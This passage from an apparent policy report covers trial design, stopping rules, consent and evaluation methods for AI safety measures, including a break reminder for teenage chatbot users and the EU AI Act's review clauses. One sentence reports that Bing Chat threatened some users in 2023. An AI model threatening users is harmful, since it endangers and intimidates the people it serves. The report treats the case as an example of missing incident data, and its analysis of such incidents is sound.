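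Several companies could pool their users in one large trial, or the team could recruit only teenagers at high risk. The team could also count a more common warning sign, such as messages about self-harm, as a proxy. If none of these is practical, the plan should state, as with red-team tests for the rarest harms, that the trial can't establish whether the reminder prevents or causes suicide attempts.

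Sleep is much easier to study. The team expects 20% of the comparison group to have a bad outcome and hopes that the reminder will cut this to 17%. The formula gives about 2,600 answers per group. However, the team also sets a margin of one percentage point, because it doesn't think a smaller benefit would be worth interrupting every teenager for. To show that the benefit is larger than the margin, it has to subtract the margin from the expected difference before squaring it:

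7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1411) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 5,900

That more than doubles the sample. If half the participants answer the final survey, the company needs about 12,000 users per group.

HM Treasury tells evaluators to publish their power calculations and to seek larger samples where missing an effect would be costly. But requiring the calculation may not be enough. *Recommendations in pre-registrations and internal review board proposals promote formal power analyses* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers asked for a power calculation were more likely to provide one but didn't plan larger samples. A regulator should therefore check whether the company can recruit as many participants as its calculation requires.

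### Analysis and stopping rule

When the team compares the groups, it counts every user in the group the computer assigned them to, including those who ignored the reminder. If it counted only those who followed the reminder, it would be comparing teenagers who have unusual self-control with everyone else.

The analysis plan also has to deal with participants who don't answer the survey. If annoyed users in the reminder group leave the app and ignore the survey, the remaining users could make the reminder look better than it was. The team therefore sends the survey to everyone it assigned to a group, by email as well as in the app. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink), an annex to the Magenta Book, suggests writing "what if" rules for such problems. In this plan, if the response rates differ by more than five percentage points, the team repeats the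 analysis with weights based on participants' sleep and distress at the start. It counts the result as unresolved unless the weighted and original analyses agree.

Results for particular ages, or for the loneliest users, are exploratory. Confidence intervals for the loneliest quarter of participants would be about twice as wide as those for the whole sample, so the trial could miss a moderate harm to the users researchers worry about most. The UK government recommends recruiting extra people from small but important groups, and a company with enough lonely users should do so.

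The company recruits in January and February 2027 and finishes the last surveys in late May, before the school holidays change bedtimes. It can't stop early just because the results look good. Blumenau and colleagues list stopping data collection early to get a significant result as a form of *p-hacking*, which means adjusting an analysis until it produces a significant result. If a team tests a useless feature at five evenly spaced points during a study and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

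An independent safety board can stop the trial early for harm. On 12 April, it compares the groups' six-week distress scores and ends the trial if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is on the side of more distress in the reminder group. It also suspends the reminder within a day if clinicians find that the reminder appears to have cut short a request for help. These rules will sometimes stop a harmless feature by mistake, which is reasonable when the participants are children.

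### The decision rule

Suppose 6,000 people in each group answer the survey, and 20% of the comparison group have a bad outcome. The table shows what the company would do for three possible results.

| Bad outcomes with the reminder | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17.0% | 3.0 (1.6 to 4.4) | Keep the reminder and give it to all users under 18 |
| 18.5% | 1.5 (0.1 to 2.9) | Repeat the trial once with new users, then withdraw the reminder unless it passes |
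| 20.5% | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.9) | Withdraw the reminder |

The company keeps the reminder only if the whole interval is above the one-point margin and withdraws it if the whole interval is below. The second result is statistically significant, but the company has to collect more data because the true benefit could be as small as a tenth of a point.

The reminder also has to pass a non-inferiority test on distress, like the Swedish trial's test for missed cancers, with a margin of two percentage points. If it fails, the company withdraws the reminder even if teenagers slept better. A reminder with no effect on distress would have about a 95% chance of passing.

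If the reminder has no effect on sleep, there is about a 72% chance that the first trial will be unresolved and the company will have to pay for another. A larger first trial would make this less likely. The company could also agree to withdraw the reminder after any result that doesn't pass, but it would then more often discard a reminder that helps.

### Consent and the ethics of withholding a reminder

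HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) recommends randomised trials only where withholding the measure doesn't create undue ethical risks. This trial probably meets that condition, because nobody knows whether a 45-minute reminder helps or harms. Giving the reminder to every teenager at once would also be an experiment on children, without a comparison group or a safety board. Withholding it would be much harder to justify if earlier trials had shown that such reminders prevent serious harm.

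An ethics committee should review the plan before recruitment. The HM Treasury manual also suggests a formal risk assessment when research poses more than minimal risk, especially to children. Participants need to know the purpose of the study, what they will have to do, how the team will use their data, and that they can leave at any time. The team asks both the teenager and a parent to agree.

Requiring parental consent protects children but makes the sample less representative. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents won't join, and they may be the ones who stay up latest. The ethics committee might allow the team to study the company's anonymous usage records for all eligible users, which would show how unusual the volunteers were. The committee shouldn't let the team secretly collect distress scores to get a better sample.

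### Data access and who should run the study

The company has to operate the reminder, but it shouldn't control the evidence, so an outside research team draws up the random assignments, receives the survey answers directly and does the analysis. The company sends the team only the data it needs, such as when each participant chatted and which reminders they saw. The team sends back totals, and the company never learns which of its users reported distress. Conversations stay on the company's systems, where the clinicians read the ones they need for the safety review.

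HM Treasury advises using independent evaluators, or having independent experts supervise the work, to make findings more credible. The case for independence is strong here because the company's interests could bias the study in either direction. A successful reminder might reduce the time people spend on the app, which could cost the company money, but a cheap reminder that passes its test could help the company argue against stricter rules. Ideally, a public body or a fund paid for by several companies would choose and pay the researchers.

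The contract should settle potential disputes before there are any results. It gives the researchers the right to publish whatever they find and prevents the company from withdrawing its data. It could also adopt the British rule that government research must be published within 12 weeks of the final version.

The researchers register the full plan before assigning anyone to a group. British government departments already have to list their evaluations on a public registry, which had more than 1,400 completed evaluations when Blumenau and colleagues wrote. But an entry needs only a title, a short description, the type of evaluation and the expected publication dates. Departments can keep the detailed plan private, or send a time-stamped copy to the government's Evaluation Task Force. That may be sensible for a small internal project, but when a trial involves thousands of children, the public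 should be able to read the criteria before the results.

### When nobody can randomise the users

If a law applies to everyone on the same day, or a company has already released a feature, evaluators can still estimate the effect without randomisation. But each alternative design depends on assumptions that randomisation would have made unnecessary or easier to defend.

A *staggered introduction* keeps some of the randomness by introducing a measure one place at a time, in random order. For example, a city could train officials who use AI to screen benefit claims, one office a month, and compare the errors in trained and untrained offices. The evaluators have to assume that offices awaiting training don't change their behaviour in anticipation. They also have to allow for other changes during the year, because more offices will be trained in later months. If managers choose the order and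 train their keenest offices first, the comparison is much weaker.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in a group that a measure affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. It would suit New York's bias audit law. Suppose researchers send out matched job applications and find that white applicants get more replies than equally qualified Black applicants. In New York, the gap in reply rates falls from six percentage points before the law to four afterwards, while in other cities it falls from seven to six. The law is then estimated to have reduced the gap by 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point.

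This calculation assumes that, without the law, the gap in New York would have changed by as much as it did elsewhere, an assumption evaluators call *parallel trends*. One round of applications before the law can't show whether the cities had been moving in parallel, so researchers would need at least two, preferably more. Even then, something else that happened in New York at the same time as the law could have changed the gap.

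The method helps somewhat even when an evaluation starts late. In another of the UK government's invented cases, evaluators arrive a year after every general practice in England has started using an AI that monitors patients with lung disease. They look back at the 300 practices that volunteered for a pilot, match their patients with similar patients elsewhere, and compare how hospital admissions changed. They set the matching rules before the analysis. But if the volunteer practices were already improving faster, the evaluators would wrongly credit the AI with some of that improvement.

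For a national law, there may be no unaffected group. In that case, the HM Treasury annex offers *interrupted time series analysis*, which projects the old trend forward and compares it with what happened. Evaluators must assume nothing else changed the trend at about the same time, which is often hard to believe when companies keep releasing new AI models.

A *regression discontinuity* compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If a law required bias audits only from employers with at least 150 staff, evaluators could compare hiring at firms with 150 to 159 staff and firms with 140 to 149, which should otherwise be much alike. The key assumption is that firms can't choose their side of the cut-off. If an unusual number of them have exactly 149 staff, some have probably stayed small to avoid the audit. Another law with the same threshold would also spoil the comparison. Even a sound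 result applies only to firms near the cut-off. The method needs many such firms, so it wouldn't work for laws that cover only a handful of the largest AI developers.

Some questions concern a single event, such as whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy caused the company to build filters against biological misuse or whether it would have built them anyway. Evaluators can use *process tracing* for these questions. They consider what evidence should exist if an explanation is true and what should exist if it is false. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group used this method to examine whether the bank's advice had influenced a government's policy.

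The HM Treasury annex describes two particularly useful kinds of evidence. In a *hoop test*, missing evidence seriously weakens an explanation, but finding it adds only a little support. For Anthropic, this might be a record that work on the filters began after the company adopted its policy. A *smoking gun* strongly supports an explanation, but its absence weakens the explanation only slightly. An example would be minutes showing that managers rejected the filters as too expensive, then approved them because the policy required it.

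Evaluators can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. Suppose they start 50% confident that the policy was responsible. The second and third columns of the table are invented estimates of how likely they would be to find each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the policy was responsible | Chance of finding it if not | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
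|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work began after the policy | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Minutes citing the policy | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The main assumption is that the evaluators have considered every serious rival explanation, such as pressure from customers or an expected law. They also need the company's internal records. If the company chooses which minutes to hand over, a smoking gun among them is much less convincing, so the evaluators should agree on which records they will see before anyone starts looking for evidence.

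## Why success criteria are left out, and the case against requiring them

A team could write the plan for the break reminder in a week or two. Most AI safety measures go into use without even a one-page version, which has at least five possible explanations. The remedy depends on which are right, because an official who fears a bad result needs different help from one who has no data.

### Administrators who can't afford a bad result

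Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, observed that politicians usually advocate a reform as though it were certain to work. Having promised success, they can't risk discovering failure, so they prefer evaluations whose results they can control. Campbell called them "trapped administrators". His mock advice to them was to collect testimonials, since people who have received help tend to be polite about it, or to compare people who finished a training programme with those who dropped out, since the finishers would probably have done better even without the programme.

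The conferences that asked reviewers whether a checklist was useful were collecting something close to testimonials. New York's refusal to find out why it received so few complaints also fits Campbell's explanation. But his evidence about motives was mostly anecdotes of administrators trying to suppress research, and some cases don't fit. The designers of the surgical checklist counted deaths even though they had a lot to lose, and the NeurIPS organisers set no threshold even though they had much less at stake. Fear of failure is probably one reason criteria are left out, but it can't be the only one.

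Companies also have a legal reason to leave out success criteria. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opposing lawyer. A written success criterion carries the same risk. If a company records that it will accept ten dangerous replies in 17,000, a lawyer for someone hurt by one of the ten can use that record in court.

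### Vague aims, rare harms, missing data and fast change

The political economist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that people who disagree about goals can still agree on a policy. Insisting on one goal might then break up the agreement. The EU's AI Act is meant to improve the internal market, promote trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and rights, and support innovation, and a rule could easily serve one of these goals at the expense of another. This is only circumstantial evidence that legislators left out success criteria to preserve agreement. A record of negotiators rejecting a proposed threshold to save a deal would be stronger evidence. Legislators could also agree on which outcomes to count without agreeing on how much each one matters.

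Other people argue that the outcome is too rare or too disputed to measure. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) includes cost and benefit tables from the draft assessment of the AI Act. The tables list the one-off cost of meeting the rules as €6,000 to €7,000 per application, and the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "Not quantifiable". A note gives the example of the economic value of avoiding an infringement of someone's rights. That value may well be impossible to calculate, but an evaluator can still count infringements.

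This explanation works well for catastrophes, which are too rare for a trial to detect, but poorly for hiring discrimination or belief in fake pictures, which researchers already measure.

Governments also lack data that companies hold. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues say the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Missing data explains much of why laws leave out success criteria, but much less of why company policies do, since a company can read its own logs. The law that creates a safety measure can also require companies to hand over the data.

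The last explanation for leaving out success criteria is that AI changes quickly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on advanced AI to rapid technological change. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its laboratory trial, and the Swedish screening trial tested software that now has a newer version. But rapid change is a better excuse for an outdated result than for a missing criterion, because a criterion takes days to write and can refer to an outcome that keeps its meaning when the software changes, such as the gap in hiring rates between two groups. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of how to measure success in the planning stage, before anyone analyses particular risks.

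Rare harms, missing data and fast change can make a result hard to get. But only fear of failure and the need for agreement explain why someone would leave out a criterion that was easy to write and check.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Some researchers think that lawmakers should wait for better evidence before adopting the most burdensome measures. In September 2024, 17 academics joined the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed days later. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Their argument has three main premises:

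- Scientists don't yet understand AI's risks well.
- A major law based on a poor understanding may do more harm than good.
- Research and monitoring can improve that understanding and, with luck, give warning while there is still time to act.

They want researchers to study *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also propose a blueprint that pairs possible developments, such as a new model capability or a proven harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely AI-assisted cyberattacks are could still agree on what to do if they began.

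Casper and colleagues mainly attack the third premise. They argue that the evidence reaching lawmakers is biased because companies choose what to disclose, fund much of the research and employ many of the researchers. Harms that are easy to measure also get more attention. And a clean record can be weak evidence of safety when a danger is new. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. By the formula for clean red-team results, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

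They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Companies can therefore benefit from a high standard of evidence, because they hold much of the evidence and gain from the delay while others look for it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules, which produce evidence and usually cost little. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

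The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also favour transparency, incident reports and perhaps a registry of capable models. The main disagreements are whether to require disclosure now or study the details first, and how much proof a ban should need. These disagreements have narrowed. By July 2025 all 17 academics and three others were recommending that governments require companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies. Casper's team had criticised five of the 17 for not disclosing their industry ties. That omission did not show that their argument was wrong, and the 2025 statement listed many such ties.

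Neither Bommasani's group nor Casper's gave its own proposals a success criterion. Casper's group has some grounds to complain that Bommasani's milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. One milestone, for example, is a taxonomy of risks, but a large one already existed, so it is unclear what would count as meeting it. Casper's group measured progress towards its own 15 goals by checking which of seven jurisdictions had adopted each one. Adoption alone doesn't show success, because a country could adopt all 15 without learning anything useful from them.

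Process rules can also have drawbacks beyond paperwork. Labelling AI-generated content is one of the 15 goals, and in some of the labelling experiments people came to doubt accurate information.

Asking for a success criterion is much less demanding than asking for proof before adoption. A legislature can admit it doesn't know whether a law will work and still write down how it will find out. However, Casper's warning also applies to success criteria, because opponents of a law could insist on a perfect criterion before allowing a vote.

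### Adopting a measure now and judging it later

Campbell proposed that politicians acting under uncertainty stake their reputations on the seriousness of a problem instead of on one solution. They would introduce Policy A as an experiment and promise to switch to Policy B if there was "no significant improvement" after five years. An official whose job is to keep working on the problem can safely learn that the first attempt failed. Campbell also wanted evaluators to judge policies and not individual administrators, because administrators who were being judged would sabotage the measurements.

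This should appeal to both sides of the AI dispute. A law that must pass a test in five years is less of a commitment, so it arguably needs less evidence at the start. It also takes effect immediately and can require companies to supply data.

The hard part is deciding what should happen if the result is unclear. Suppose a law prevents a fifth of some harm, but the evaluation has only a 30% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the law expires unless evaluators find a benefit, it has a 70% chance of expiring even though it works. But if laws stay in force unless evaluators can rule out a worthwhile benefit, a useless law will usually stay in force too.

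Someone gains from poor data whichever default the legislature chooses. If the law will expire unless it is shown to have a benefit, regulated companies have a reason to supply bad records or none. A legislature could remove that incentive by extending the law automatically whenever companies fail to provide the data it requires.

### What the EU has promised to evaluate

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020. Among other things, it told officials that the report "should make clear what success would look like". The assessment published in April 2021 included a provisional list of indicators, some of which appear below.

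| Aim | Indicator | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | Serious incidents and breaches of rights, in total and as a share of applications in use and of citizens affected | The count rises when reporting improves |
| Investment and innovation | AI investment and the share of companies using AI | Both could grow without the law |
| Enforcement | Recalls and withdrawals, with fewer counting as better | A vigilant regulator may order more of them |
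| A single market | Public trust in AI and the number of conflicting national laws | People may trust AI that doesn't deserve it |

None of these indicators had a target value. The Commission had a baseline for uptake because it had surveyed companies' use of AI in spring 2020. It planned to get incident figures from reports required by the new law, so it would have no earlier figures to compare them with.

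Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets dates for evaluating the law but no criteria for success. The Commission must consider changes to the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, report on several parts of the law by August 2028, and evaluate the whole law by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The 2028 reports must pay particular attention to regulators' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, which are mostly inputs and outputs. No evaluation result automatically changes or repeals the Act.

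The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not change Article 112, so the 2029 evaluation it requires will have much less evidence to draw on.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Time in force before the 2029 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 | 20 months instead of 36 |
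| AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months instead of 24 |

The delay's one advantage for evaluators is that regulators have another year to collect baseline figures on hiring software and the other listed uses, if they choose to.

The amendments also show that lawmakers don't wait for scheduled evaluations. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The new version requires only measures to support their learning. It cites companies' experience and data on the burden of complying as reasons, but no measurement of whether staff had learned anything. The burden may have been excessive, especially for small firms. But lawmakers had evidence about the burden before they had evidence about the benefits, as Casper and colleagues would have predicted.

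The Act does contain something like a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a law or power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act last five years, and it must report on them at least nine months before they expire. Unlike powers under an ordinary sunset clause, they then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

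### A sunset clause that took effect

The 1994 US federal ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" and large ammunition magazines came closer to Campbell's proposal. Congress wrote the ban to expire after ten years. It also told the attorney general to study the ban's effect on violent and drug-trafficking crime and to report within 30 months. But Congress didn't specify how large an effect would justify renewal, or connect the study to the expiry.

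The first evaluation, led by the criminologists Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper, came out in 1997. Their best estimate was that the ban had contributed to a 6.7% fall in gun murders, but they had only one year of data and couldn't rule out chance. The banned weapons had accounted for only a modest share of gun murders, and people could keep the ones they already owned, so any large effect would have taken years to appear. In 2004 Koper concluded that the effects of a renewed ban would probably be small at best, and perhaps too small to measure reliably.

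Congress let the ban expire that September. Supporters could argue that ten years was too short to judge the ban, and opponents could argue that it had failed. The sunset clause had forced a decision, but without a threshold for success, the evaluation couldn't settle the argument. Thirty months was also a poor deadline for a measure that would take effect slowly. An AI law could have the same problem if its effects depend on companies gradually replacing old systems.

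### Deterrence, learning and signalling

Some measures are meant to work without much visible activity. If a regulator never imposes a fine, the threat of it may have deterred every violation, or companies may have realised that nobody was checking. An evaluator can tell which happened by measuring how often companies break the rule, rather than how often they are fined.

Campbell gives an example from Connecticut, which began a severe crackdown on speeding after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell was more cautious, because deaths had often moved up or down by similar amounts and a lower year usually follows a record one. Even if deaths varied only by chance around a constant rate, a change of 40 or more would occur about one year in ten. But deaths then kept falling, which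 they hadn't done before, so Campbell concluded that the crackdown had probably helped somewhat.

Deterrence can have an ordinary success criterion. For New York's hiring law, the city could set a target for the share of employers that break the rules and inspect a random sample each year to measure it.

A measure can also be worthwhile because people learn from it, even if it prevents no harm directly. The criterion should then name a question and a decision that depends on the answer. For example, a legislature could require companies to report serious incidents for two years so that a regulator can estimate how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice. The rule succeeds if the estimate is precise enough to decide whether chatbots need a stricter rule, even if the harm turns out to be rare. It fails if the regulator receives thousands of reports but can't tell how many conversations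 they came from.

Signalling is harder to judge, because its supporters can nearly always find someone who received the signal. To test whether it was influencing competitors as it hoped, Anthropic could have named the practices it wanted them to copy, set a date, and said how it would recognise copying. A government that wants a law to establish a norm could survey developers before and after, asking whether they know about the rule and think their competitors follow it.

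### When a requirement would be a mistake

A signal may also express a judgment that doesn't depend on results. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It has also banned systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Even if an evaluation found that users had moved to foreign websites and the number of images hadn't fallen, legislators would still have good reason to keep the ban, since making the images wrongs the people in them. A rule that repealed the ban after a poor result would therefore be a mistake. Regulators could still set a criterion for enforcement, such as the share of known "nudification" apps that remain available to European users, and change their methods if that share didn't fall.

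Requiring a full criterion would also be a mistake in an emergency. If a company discovers that its chatbot is giving out working instructions for a weapon, it should block the instructions that day and decide later how to test whether the block is causing too many refusals. Very cheap measures don't justify an expensive evaluation either, so a company doesn't need a control group when it corrects a misleading sentence in its help pages.

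For the rarest catastrophes, requiring proof of success could rule out the measures that are hardest to test. A legislature could instead accept an open admission of the kind Kaur recommends for red-team tests, provided the company also names an intermediate step that someone will check and the finding that would lead to a change. For example, outside experts could try once a year to break through the security meant to stop the theft of a dangerous model. The company would have to fix any route they found and withstand a second attempt before training a more capable model.
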